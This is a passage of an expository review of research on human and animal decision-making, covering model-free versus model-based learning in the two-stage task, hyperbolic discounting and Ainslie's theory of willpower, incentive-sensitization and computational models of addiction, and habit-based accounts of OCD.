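Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare questioned whether the model-free signal was real. In their post about the work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they describe finding results that neither kind of learning could explain and concluding that the players had misunderstood the game. They rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a physical reason for each rare event, with the player travelling by magic carpet in one version and by spaceship in another. The chances stayed the same, but on average people behaved much more like pure planners.

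Feher da Silva and Hare's 2018 poster of the same title reports a median w of 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a much larger repeat with 206 people. With the story instructions, the median was 0.76 for one version and 0.79 for the other, although only 45 people took part across the two versions.

In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare argue that many apparent mixtures come from people who plan with a mistaken model of the game. In one simulation, they built a planner that learned a lot from results on the usual screen (a learning rate of 0.8) and little from results on the rare one (0.2), as someone might if they thought rare events were flukes. With the same starting values as before, a win on the usual screen makes this planner favour A by 0.16, while a win on the rare screen makes it favour B by 0.04. Averaged over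 the two, winning makes it more likely to repeat its choice, which is the standard sign of model-free control. The usual analysis wrongly classed the planner as a mixture, although nothing in the program is model-free.

This shows that the usual evidence is ambiguous, but it does not rule out model-free control. Another group repeated the magic-carpet experiment with 59 people and again found a mixture, even after excluding everyone who had failed a comprehension question. Good instructions may also hide how people behave when nobody explains the rules. Neuroscience News' *How Good Are We at Finding Optimal Solutions to Complex Problems?* describes an experiment in which about 200 people had to work out a version of the task from experience. Only a small minority came to use a model-based strategy, even after extensive practice.

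The opposite mistake is also possible. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a simplified version of the task, like those being developed for animals, and found that a purely model-free program could look like a planner. The program was more likely to pick the better option when it already valued that option highly, and picking the better option made it more likely to reach the usual screen and win. When it repeated its choice after such a win, it did so partly because of the high value it had stored beforehand, but in the standard analysis this was incorrectly counted as evidence of planning.

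An extra term in the analysis corrects that problem, but Akam and colleagues describe another program that still appears to plan after the correction. It learns a rule such as "the last win was on blue, so choose B", without representing where B leads. It also wins more often than the ordinary model-free program. An animal trained for thousands of trials could well learn such a rule and look as if it were planning.

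The original version also gives people little reason to plan. With the best settings, Akam and colleagues' model-based program won on 55.7% of trials and their model-free program on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice at both steps. A person who doesn't plan loses nothing, so a low w might reflect a sensible use of effort rather than a habit overriding a plan.

*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* provides some of the better evidence for model-free control. It tested another explanation, that a player might decide on both choices in advance, such as "left, then right", and carry them out whatever colour comes up. If she then repeated the sequence after a win, she would look model-free even though she had planned it. The researchers replaced the win-or-nothing outcomes with scores from −5 to 5, which should stop planned sequences from mimicking model-free control. People still showed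 the model-free pattern, along with signs of using planned sequences. A mistaken model of the game might still explain some of this.

Other influences fit neither category. Gijsen and colleagues reanalysed four sets of data and found that about half of the players were sensitive to how much they could learn from an option as well as how much it was likely to pay. People probably use both stored values and plans, but w is a poor measure of how far a separate habit system controls someone's behaviour. This matters when researchers use w to study compulsion.

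### Impulsive and patient valuation

People change their minds as a reward gets close, which is perhaps the more tempting reason to believe in two systems. A smoker may sincerely decide on Sunday to quit on Friday, then prefer a cigarette when Friday comes.

In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen reported brain-imaging evidence for two systems involved in choosing between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Parts of the brain rich in dopamine connections, including the ventral striatum, were more active when one of the options was available the same day. Areas at the side of the frontal lobe and in the parietal lobe were active for all the choices, and were relatively more active than the first group when people chose the later reward over an immediate one. McClure and colleagues concluded that one system responds especially to immediate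 rewards and the other evaluates rewards more evenly over time.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this in 2007 by offering people $20 immediately or a larger amount later, and using each person's choices to calculate what the delayed amounts were worth to them. If the ventral striatum belonged to an impatient system, its activity should have fallen with delay faster than the person's own valuations did. Instead, activity there and in two other supposedly impulsive areas tracked those valuations, falling more steeply with delay in impatient people than in patient ones.

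This also suggests another explanation for the earlier result. People usually value an immediate reward more than the same reward later, so an area that tracks value in general would be more active when an immediate reward was on offer, and could be mistaken for an impulsive system. Other areas may still influence the final choice, but Kable and Glimcher's finding removes much of the reason to think that the brain has separate impatient and patient systems for valuing rewards.

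### How one rule can produce a change of mind

A single rule for valuing delayed rewards can explain why people change their minds. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses value quickly over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the amount, D is the delay, and k is how strongly the person discounts delay. Suppose k is 0.2 per day, and she can have 50 now or 100 in ten days. The 50 keeps its full value because there is no delay, while the 100 is worth 100/(1 + 0.2 × 10), or about 33, so she takes the 50.

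Now suppose she considers the same choice twenty days earlier. The 50 is now twenty days away and worth 10, while the 100 is thirty days away and worth about 14.3. She prefers to wait for the 100, and she sincerely means to do so. Her preference changes five days before the smaller reward is due:

| Days until the smaller reward | Value of 50 | Value of 100, ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 14.3 |
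| 10 | 16.7 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 | 50 | 33.3 |

Her preference switched on the fifth day because the delays had changed. The rule and the value of k stayed the same, and no second system took over. If she had discounted by a fixed proportion each day, known as exponential discounting, her preference would never have reversed, because each passing day would have raised both values by the same proportion. With a loss of 10% a day, for example, she would prefer the 50 both now and twenty days earlier.

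A reversal of preference alone can't show whether people have one valuation process or two. A single process can produce a reversal, and so can a special attraction to immediate rewards, as in the theory of McClure and colleagues. Sincere resolutions followed by sincere lapses are therefore not evidence for two processes.

### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie built a theory of willpower on these reversals, and set it out in *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001). A person who expects her preference to change has a reason to prevent the choice she would make later. She might throw away her cigarettes on Sunday, or give a friend money that she will lose if she smokes on Friday. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, some pigeons learned to peck a key whose only effect was to prevent a later offer of a small, immediate reward, so that they got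 a larger, delayed one.

Often the person has nothing to throw away and must rely on her resolution. Ainslie compares this to a bargain between successive selves with partly conflicting interests. Today's self would most like to smoke today and have all the later selves abstain. But it can't control them, and if she smokes today, she has good reason to expect she will smoke tomorrow too. Today's choice then becomes a test case for many later ones. Ainslie likens this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates because a single defection would end the cooperation.

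Suppose the choice between 50 now and 100 in ten days comes up every ten days. A person who considers only today's choice prefers the 50. But if she treats it as also settling the next five choices, she compares two series of six rewards. With k still at 0.2, the smaller rewards are worth about 93.9 in total today and the larger ones about 95.5, so she prefers to wait. With only five choices in total, she would still prefer the smaller rewards, which would be worth about 89.4 against 87.8. Whether she waits therefore depends on how many future choices she believes today's choice will settle.

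This also explains why "just this once" is dangerous to a resolution, and why a resolution protects a smoker less the better she is at finding exceptions. If she can convince herself that a wedding is a genuine exception, she no longer takes today's cigarette as evidence about tomorrow's, and she is back to weighing a single cigarette against a distant benefit.

Ainslie's selves are the same person at different times, with the same rule for valuing rewards and mostly the same information. They can seem like separate agents because one may make plans that another tries to evade. For example, a smoker who hides her cigarettes on Sunday so that she won't smoke on Friday will probably remember on Friday where she put them.

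## Why do people with addiction pursue drugs they no longer enjoy?

Ainslie's theory explains why a smoker gives in when a cigarette is close, but it assumes that she values the cigarette highly. Some people with addictions say they get little pleasure from the drug they keep taking. Others relapse months after their last dose, when withdrawal is long over. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) attribute both facts to the difference between "wanting" a reward and liking it. "Wanting" is the pull that the reward or its cues exert through dopamine, and liking is the pleasure the reward gives.

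Robinson and Berridge, however, find little evidence that people usually come to like their drug less as addiction develops. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. A theory of addiction therefore needs to explain why wanting outgrows pleasure, whether or not the pleasure fades.

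### Liking without "wanting"

In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine produced the pleasure of drugs, food and sex. Experimenters can judge how much a rat likes a taste from its face, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. To test the dopamine theory, they used a toxin to remove 98 to 99% of the dopamine from the striatum of some rats. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when the experimenters ran a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats showed the normal signs of liking it. They could also still learn to dislike the taste, so their expressions were not just a fixed reflex.

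*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) describes evidence against the possibility that the rats simply couldn't move well enough to eat. Mice genetically unable to make dopamine climb the walls of their cages without difficulty, but if left alone they would starve while surrounded by tasty food. When helped to eat, they still prefer sugar to less tasty options. Similarly, people with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, rated sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people did, even when they were apathetic about such rewards.

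Animals can also "want" something they don't like. Rats normally keep away from an electrified rod after one or two shocks. When experimenters paired the rod with stimulation of the amygdala, a region that can recruit the dopamine system, the rats hovered over the rod, touched it repeatedly, and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The shocks were still unpleasant. This behaviour required direct brain stimulation, and Robinson and Berridge think that "wanting" a drug without liking it at all happens in only a few extreme cases of human addiction, if any.

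### How a drug gains its pull

Many effects of a drug weaken with repeated use (tolerance), but others grow stronger (sensitization). In the 1980s, researchers found that repeated doses of amphetamine or cocaine made rats more and more active, and that the drugs came to release more dopamine in their brains. The gaps between doses affected how much the rats sensitized. Some rats sensitized much more readily than others, depending on factors including their genes, sex, hormones and past stress. Sensitization lasted for months or years after the last dose.

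Robinson and Berridge's theory is that repeated, intermittent drug use sensitizes a vulnerable person's dopamine system. That system produces "wanting" rather than pleasure, so the "wanting" grows even if the pleasure does not. Sights and places the person associates with the drug come to trigger this "wanting" and can still do so years later.

A sensitized dopamine system overreacts to cues rather than being overactive all the time, so urges come in bursts, and stress or excitement makes them stronger. Craving also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, then begin to crave a cigarette as the landing approaches. If lack of nicotine were the only cause, the craving should build throughout the flight.

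Critics of the theory pointed to rats that took cocaine for six or more hours a day and behaved as if they were addicted, but did not seem sensitized. However, when experimenters waited 30 days after the last dose, the sensitization appeared, which suggests that tolerance had temporarily hidden it. Rats that took cocaine in short binges with breaks, which is closer to how most people use it, showed marked sensitization and behaved in more addiction-like ways than the rats with long, continuous access.

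### Evidence from people

Marian Fischman let cocaine users press either of two buttons for an infusion. One day, one button delivered salt water and the other delivered a very low dose of cocaine. The dose was so low that the users felt no pleasure or arousal, and the researchers detected no effect on the heart or circulation. The users insisted that both buttons gave placebo and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar experiment, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they described as placebo, but they did not work for actual placebo.

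These experiments suggest that a drug can influence people's choices without their realising it. This could help explain why people sometimes relapse without a strong craving, although craving usually makes relapse more likely. The experiments don't prove that the users felt nothing, because people may fail to report a faint sensation.

Treatment for Parkinson's disease provides more direct evidence that dopamine can cause compulsive behaviour. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or show behavioural addictions. Some modern medications stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges. In some patients, these urges lead to compulsive gambling, sex, shopping or binge eating.

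Some patients also take much more than their prescribed amount of L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and a few visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. These patients don't like the medicine any more than other patients do. In brain scans taken while patients looked at pictures related to addictions, L-dopa raised dopamine more in those with these problems than in those without them. Many patients on dopamine drugs never develop such problems, so stimulating the dopamine system is evidently not enough to cause them.

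### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), offers a different account of how dopamine could cause addiction. Redish proposed that the reward prediction error never falls to zero with an addictive drug, because the drug raises dopamine chemically, whatever the user expected. Cocaine acts on dopamine directly. Other drugs take indirect routes: as *Multisystem regulation of reward and addiction* describes, nicotine excites dopamine neurons, while alcohol and opioids reduce the inhibition that normally restrains them. In Redish's model, the error becomes:

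δ = max{γ[r + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D}

D is the extra signal from the drug. The other symbols mean the same as before, except that γ now also discounts the reward. The "max" takes the larger quantity, so the error never falls below D.

Suppose that food and a drug both give a reward of 10, that the drug also has a D of 1, and that the learning rate is 0.1. To keep things simple, ignore discounting and let each trial end with the reward. The value of the drug then rises by at least 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 with every dose:

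| Rewards received | Value of food | Value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 107.7 |

The value of food levels off at 10, but the value of the drug keeps rising because the error can't fall below D. If the drug instead added 1 to an ordinary prediction error, its value would settle at 11, where the error is zero (10 − 11 + 1 = 0), and the learner would treat the drug as a slightly better food.

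Redish's simulated user chooses between options in proportion to their values. In this example, it would choose the drug over food 64% of the time after 100 doses and 92% of the time after 1,000. If the alternative were worth 30 instead of 10, those figures would fall to 37% and 78%. So a better alternative still makes an experienced user choose the drug less often, but the effect is smaller than in a newer user. Redish suggests this is why paying people to stay off cocaine works only partly, and why it should work best early on.

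Redish doubted that the value of a drug really grows without limit. In another version of the model, each dose made dopamine about 1% less effective. The values then stayed finite, but the simulated user behaved in much the same way.

### How the model has fared

The model predicted that cocaine would prevent blocking, the failure to learn about a second cue when a first one already predicts the reward. Cocaine should always produce a positive error, so the animal should learn about the second cue too. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that the first cue blocked learning about the second, as it does with food.

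In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) tested another prediction of Redish's model, that even a small dose of cocaine adds to a lever's value. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under the model, the remaining lever should have become more valuable, but the results did not fit this.

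Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, accepts both results but suggests that the model may apply only to the minority of animals that become addicted. A 2014 experiment by Jaffe and colleagues provides some support. Food produced normal blocking in all of their rats, and nicotine did so in most of them. In the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine, blocking failed for nicotine but not for food. Their normal learning about food strengthens the evidence, but it supports a much narrower claim than the original model made.

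Pascoli, Python and colleagues measured dopamine in mice as they learned to press one lever for a drop of fat solution and another for a brief artificial stimulation of their dopamine neurons (*Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, 2026). As the mice learned, the dopamine response to the delivery of fat disappeared, but the response to the stimulation persisted, as Redish's model requires. Yet when 68 trained mice could choose between the two, only 19% preferred the stimulation. About 40% preferred the fat, and the rest had no clear preference.

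A mouse's preference depended on how much dopamine the cue for each reward released (correlation 0.55), not on how much the rewards themselves released. A dopamine signal that learning doesn't cancel is therefore not enough to make an animal prefer an artificial reward. But when Pascoli and colleagues increased the stimulation from 2 bursts to 30, about half of the 27 mice they tested switched to preferring it.

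Robinson and Berridge's theory fits the importance of cues more naturally than Redish's model does. In Redish's model, dopamine teaches the brain a value that guides later choices, while in Robinson and Berridge's theory it makes a cue attractive at that moment. Heck and colleagues review experiments in which a lever appears just before food drops into a dish. Some rats approach and gnaw the lever, and others go to the dish. Both groups learn equally well that the lever predicts food, but the dopamine response moves from the food to the lever only in the rats that approach the lever. If dopamine signaled only prediction error, the response should move in both groups. The rats attracted to the lever are also more likely to take drugs and to relapse.

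In other experiments, a sudden rise in dopamine made animals "want" a cue they had learned to dislike, without any new learning. Dopamine may both drive learning and make cues attractive, so both accounts could be partly right. But *Disordered gambling* points out another problem with Redish's original model. The model implies that only drugs can create an addiction, yet people also become addicted to gambling.

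### Relief from withdrawal and weakened control

A much older explanation is that people start taking a drug for pleasure and keep taking it to avoid feeling bad. Richard Solomon and John Corbit formalised this in 1974 as opponent-process theory. The drug produces a pleasant reaction, and the body responds with an unpleasant one that pushes mood back towards normal. With repeated use, the unpleasant reaction becomes stronger and lasts longer.

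For example, suppose a first dose produces a pleasure of 10 and an opposing reaction of 2. The user feels 8 while the drug is active and −2 when it wears off. If the opposing reaction grows to 9, she feels 1 during the same dose and −9 afterwards, and another dose is the quickest way to feel better. George Koob and colleagues later proposed that the opposing reaction comes from the brain's stress systems, especially a signalling chemical called CRF.

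Relief from distress clearly motivates a lot of drug use, but it doesn't easily explain why people often relapse after detoxification, when withdrawal is over, or why cocaine is highly addictive even though withdrawal from it can be fairly mild and short. The evidence about corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), a brain chemical involved in stress, is also ambiguous. Both food and stress trigger its release in the amygdala. Stimulating CRF neurons in some areas makes rats pursue rewards harder without apparent distress, and the rats even seek out the stimulation.

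The two theories are partly compatible, because opioid withdrawal makes people feel ill and also seems to make drug cues more attractive. Someone in withdrawal may therefore take the drug both to relieve the illness and because the cues attract them, and the cues still attract them after withdrawal ends.

Weakened control by the front of the brain is another part of the explanation. Robinson and Berridge accept that drugs can impair judgement, and that some people have poor control before they take any drug. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, gives weakened inhibition a larger role in explaining why people continue despite knowing the harm. But poor control alone does not explain why a person craves heroin specifically, or why the urge is so strong. It probably matters most when combined with a strong urge, and a given lapse could come from a stronger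 urge or weaker control.

### Compelled or chosen?

Addiction is compulsive almost by definition if it only means repeating an act despite harm or against a stated wish to stop. The dispute is about whether people with addictions could do otherwise. A prominent book in this dispute, Gene Heyman's *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice*, treats addiction as a choice rather than a disease. Lewis (2011) reviews it in *Dopamine and the Neural "Now"*.

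Robinson and Berridge estimate that only 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and report that fewer than 4% of people prescribed opioids for pain go on to problematic use. Many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. These findings are hard to reconcile with the popular idea that drugs take away everyone's ability to choose, although Robinson and Berridge suggest that many who stop never became strongly sensitized.

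People with addictions also respond to incentives. In contingency management, a clinic gives patients vouchers or other rewards when tests show they have not used the drug, and this helps many of them abstain. Asking people to imagine specific future events can also reduce their drug use. In experiments from Serge Ahmed's laboratory, rats that would press a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharin still usually chose saccharin when they could have either.

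Heyman's critics can accept all of this. Aristotle's example of compulsion was a person carried off by the wind, who contributes nothing to the movement. Robinson and Berridge agree that addiction is not like that. They compare it to the hunger of a starving person, which acts through her choices and which she may resist many times before giving in. Suppose someone who has quit meets ten temptations a day and has a 99% chance of resisting each one. If the outcomes are independent, her chance of resisting them all for 30 days is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. She would very probably relapse even though she was able to resist each temptation.

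Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, look for a middle position of this kind. People have little direct control over their dopamine systems, but they may still be able to control how those systems affect what they do. Similarly, we can't stop a stick half under water from looking bent, but we don't have to treat it as bent.

In a 2024 opinion paper, Heinz and colleagues argued that animal experiments are a poor model of compulsion in people, because the experimenters punish the animal immediately, while many of the harms of human addiction come later. They also argued that drug taking can become a habit without the person losing the general ability to act on her goals. *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change* (Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues, 2025) restates and defends the 2024 paper.

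Ersche replied that the harm need not be immediate, because most patients know about it and continue anyway. Ersche defines compulsivity as continuing with actions that no longer suit the situation. Heinz and colleagues consider this too broad, because it would include some behaviour in bipolar and psychotic disorders. Lee Hogarth objected that attributing addiction to habits portrays drug users as intellectually impaired. Heinz and colleagues answered that everyone relies on habits, such as when driving while having a complicated conversation, and that they had found no general deficit in goal-directed decisions among people with alcohol disorders.

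Heinz and colleagues and Ersche disagree less about the facts than this suggests. Ersche agrees that people with addictions are not robots and may pursue a drug in a goal-directed way when an unexpected opportunity comes up. Both accept that many people find it very hard to stop even when they want to. The evidence seems to support calling such drug use compulsive in Robinson and Berridge's sense but not in Aristotle's.

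### What kind of division is this?

No fixed routine could handle getting money for drugs, finding a new dealer and negotiating a price. Redish gives the example of a person who robs a shop to pay for drugs. The person does this planning herself, even though it looks sophisticated enough to be the work of a separate agent. She uses everything she knows and is usually aware of what she is doing. If she lies about it, she is generally lying to other people, not hiding a plan from herself.

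Fischman's cocaine users come closest to containing a separate agent, because they modestly preferred one of two buttons but could not report a difference between them. But this preference does not require a hidden planner. A signal from the drug could have made one button slightly more attractive, and the users could have followed that attraction without noticing it.

Most of the evidence therefore fits the view that signals compete and that the one for the drug is so strong that it often wins, after which the person uses their full ability to plan to get the drug. Separate decision systems may also play a part. Rats preferred cocaine in one test and saccharin in another. Redish thinks this happened because each test engaged a different decision system, although a single system might also value the two rewards differently when the effort required changes.

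Some lapses involve no obvious craving or plan. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He had lit up automatically when he finished the apple.

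## Are compulsions habits that override goals?

Guthrie lit his cigarette without noticing, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may be aware of each of the forty times she washes her hands in a day. She may sincerely say that one wash would have been enough and still wash again, even though her skin is raw and she is late for work.

*Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Guo, Neo and McNaughton, 2026) gives the standard psychiatric definition of obsessions and compulsions. Obsessions are recurrent, unwanted thoughts, urges or images that usually cause distress. Compulsions are acts, including mental ones such as counting, that a person feels driven to perform in response to an obsession or according to rigid rules. They are meant to relieve distress or prevent something dreaded, but are clearly excessive or have no realistic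 connection with what they are meant to prevent. For example, someone may flick a light switch to prevent a traffic accident while knowing that the switch does not affect traffic.

According to *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders*, patients often describe their compulsions as unwanted habits. Some neuroscientists think compulsions literally are habits.

### The habit hypothesis

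In 2000, Ann Graybiel and Scott Rauch proposed that OCD is a disorder of habit learning, because it seemed to involve the same loops between the frontal cortex and the striatum as habits do. Gillan and Robbins develop the idea in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* (2014). Brain scans of patients most consistently show unusual activity in the caudate and in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. The caudate is the human counterpart of the dorsomedial striatum, which rats need in order to adjust their actions when a reward's value changes.

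On this view, the woman at the sink knows another wash isn't worth doing and wants to stop, but the sight of the tap triggers washing anyway. Gillan and Robbins also suggest that obsessions may sometimes result from compulsions. A patient who keeps feeling an urge to wash might conclude that she is afraid of germs, since that would explain the urge.

If compulsions are habits that override goals, they would be a good example of separate controllers in one person. But the overlap between the brain regions involved in habits and compulsions is weak evidence for this, since those regions do many other things. The hypothesis needs a behavioural test for habits.

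### Testing for a habit

The usual test is outcome devaluation. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by following the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

The last step matters because a rat that received the pellets again could learn directly that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without pellets, it has to combine its knowledge that pressing brings pellets with its knowledge that pellets are no longer worth having. Researchers call the pressing goal-directed if the rat presses less, and a habit if it presses as much as before. They often train two responses for two different foods and devalue only one of the foods, so that they can tell a drop in the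 response for that food from a general loss of interest.

The test's weakness is that it identifies a habit by something the animal fails to do. A rat might instead keep pressing because it never learned which response produced which food, or because it still wants the food. A person might also keep responding because they misunderstood the instructions or didn't believe them.

### What patients do

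In the first of three experiments that Gillan and Robbins review, people learned by trial and error which responses earned points. The experimenters then made some outcomes worthless. Patients with OCD kept responding for the worthless outcomes more than other people did. But they had also learned less about which response led to which outcome, so they may not have known enough to adjust.

In the second experiment, people chose between two wheels that displayed possible winnings and their probabilities. The choices did not repeat, so habits could not form. Healthy people considered how much they might regret each choice. Patients did this less, even though they felt regret more strongly when it came, and they gave expected winnings as much weight as healthy people did. So at least some of their difficulty seems to come from comparing future outcomes rather than from excessive habit.

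The third experiment comes closest to a compulsion, because it involved avoiding harm. Participants wore electrodes on both wrists. One signal predicted a shock to the left wrist and another predicted a shock to the right, and pressing the correct pedal prevented the shock. After participants had practiced this many times, the experimenters disconnected the electrode on one wrist in full view of the participant and continued to show both signals.

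Both groups kept responding to the signal for the wrist that was still connected. Patients responded more than controls to the signal for the disconnected wrist, although before the long practice they had controlled their responses well. They understood which signal went with which wrist and rated a shock to the disconnected wrist as very unlikely. When asked why they had continued, many said it was a habit, but some said they thought they could still get a shock, even though they had given the low ratings only moments earlier.

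Gillan and Robbins take these answers as early support for their idea that people invent fears to explain their urges. Some patients may also have pressed on purpose, as a precaution. Moving a foot takes very little effort. Someone who minds a shock a hundred times as much as a press should keep pressing as long as she thinks the chance of a shock is above 1%, and she could honestly call a 2% chance very unlikely. Controls had the same option and used it less, but patients may have minded the shocks more. Gillan and Robbins found no direct link between patients' general anxiety and their persistence, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

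Another experiment weakened the connection between an action and its outcome instead of making the outcome worthless. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* reports that patients had trouble adjusting their behaviour even though they said they knew the action now made less difference. This is closer to the woman's situation at the sink than a simple failure to learn is.

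### Compulsivity in the general population

Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, looked for the same pattern in people recruited online, without screening them for diagnoses. Participants answered questionnaires about their symptoms and played the two-step task, which separates planning (model-based choice) from repeating whatever was last rewarded. Among the first 548 people, each standard deviation increase in OCD symptoms was associated with 14% less model-based choice, relative to the average. Symptoms of depression and anxiety showed no such link.

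Gillan and colleagues asked a second sample of 1,413 people 209 questions about nine kinds of symptom, then used a statistical method to group questions that people tended to answer alike. One group combined compulsive behaviour with intrusive thoughts, and drew on questions about OCD, eating disorders and alcohol addiction. For each standard deviation increase in people's scores on this group, model-based choice was 17% lower. The association held after adjusting for age, IQ and gender, and was specific to this group of symptoms.

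We can infer little about any individual from a 17% reduction. In *Using smartphones to optimise and scale-up the assessment of model-based planning*, Donegan, Brown and colleagues (2023) planned a follow-up using a correlation of 0.12 from the earlier data. With a correlation of that size, compulsivity accounts for about 1.4% of the differences between people in model-based choice (0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144).

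People with more compulsive symptoms planned less, but the study found no sign that they had stronger stored values. Their symptoms were unrelated to the model-free part of their choices. Gillan and colleagues point out that the model-free measure probably captures slowly learned habits poorly, so this result doesn't rule out a stronger role for them. A person can be worse at planning without being more governed by habit.

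### Extending the hypothesis to drugs

*Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* (van Timmeren and Clark, 2026) reviews a similar account of addiction, proposed by Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins. In their account, a person first takes a drug for its effects. With long use, control passes from the ventral to the dorsal striatum, and places or objects associated with the drug come to trigger its use whatever the consequences. This differs from incentive sensitization, in which cues make the drug more attractive, because the cue in a pure habit triggers the action without making its outcome more attractive.

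Animal experiments support parts of this account, but van Timmeren and Clark report that studies of people with drug addictions have not consistently found an imbalance between goals and habits. Researchers mostly taught participants a new habit unrelated to drugs, so the studies may have missed drug-specific habits. The evidence about gambling is also mixed. In three studies, people with gambling problems used model-based control less than other people did. But when 30 regular slot-machine players did the two-step task in a casino and in a café, they planned more in the casino, although a theory based on triggered habits implies that they would plan less there.

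*Bad habits–good goals?* (Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should stop treating habit and compulsion as the same thing. Researchers test for habit by checking whether an animal keeps responding when it no longer wants the outcome. They usually test for compulsion by checking whether it keeps responding when it also gets a shock or a bitter taste. An animal could pass the second test simply because it wants the outcome very much. If compulsion were just an extreme form of habit, the two measures should correlate, but Giannone and colleagues found no robust correlations between them in the literature.

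### The trouble with making habits in people

If long practice turns actions into habits, experimenters should be able to produce habits by giving people more practice. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to do this. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group did not.

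Other researchers could not reproduce the effect. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to induce habits in people. Two later groups, one working at several sites and one using a brain scanner as Tricomi had, also found that extra training made no difference. But both groups found that most participants kept pressing for the devalued snack even after short training. They concluded that a single day of training on the task was enough to produce habits.

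Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat it on the spot and could save it for later. So the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that earned money. They trained one group for two blocks and the other for twelve, then told participants that one of the two pictures would now cost them money.

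All 107 students in the main analysis had passed a test of which picture went with which reward. Overall, both groups responded much less for the reward that had become a loss, and extra training made no reliable difference, as the researchers had predicted. When the researchers sorted students by how much they adjusted, 77% of the longer-trained group were in the more flexible category, compared with 56% of the other group, which is the opposite of what a habit theory predicts. The less flexible category even included some students who never pressed for the devalued reward during the test, because they had pressed so little beforehand that their responses could hardly drop.

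The students who rated the devalued reward as less unpleasant also adjusted less (correlation 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two snack studies and found weaker correlations of the same kind, 0.20 and 0.28. They had not planned these comparisons, and correlations of this size leave most of the variation unexplained. Even so, the correlations are a good reason to doubt that everyone who keeps responding after devaluation is acting out of habit.

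People do still form habits. In an experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, people learned which key to press for each of four pictures, and then had to learn new keys for two of them. When they had very little time to prepare, those who had practised for four days pressed the old keys by mistake more often than those who had practised once. With slightly more time, the difference disappeared. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* also reports an effect of longer training, in a phone game, but the most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, despite getting more practice.

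Healthy people seem able to override a laboratory habit as soon as they have a moment to think, which poses a difficulty for the habit hypothesis of OCD. The woman at the sink has all morning to think, yet she keeps washing. Either something in OCD prevents her from overriding the habit, or her washing is a different kind of behaviour from the habits these experiments produce.

### A month of practice

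Banca, Herrojo Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, studied habits without relying on devaluation alone. They asked 32 patients with OCD and 33 healthy people to practise two sequences of six finger movements on a piano-like phone app every day for a month. Participants had to complete at least 120 practice sessions of 20 correct sequences each, or 2,400 sequences in all. If patients form habits unusually easily, their movements should have become automatic sooner than those of the healthy group.

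Instead, both groups reached a similar level of automatic performance, although the patients said they were more prone to habits in daily life. When the researchers later offered more money for a new sequence than for a practised one, both groups took the money into account.

Patients and controls differed when the choice depended on physical effort. Patients preferred the familiar sequences even when a new one would have taken less work, and this preference was stronger in those with more severe compulsions. Patients had also practised more, with a median of 130 sessions against 122 for controls. The patients with the strongest preference reported some relief from their symptoms after the study.

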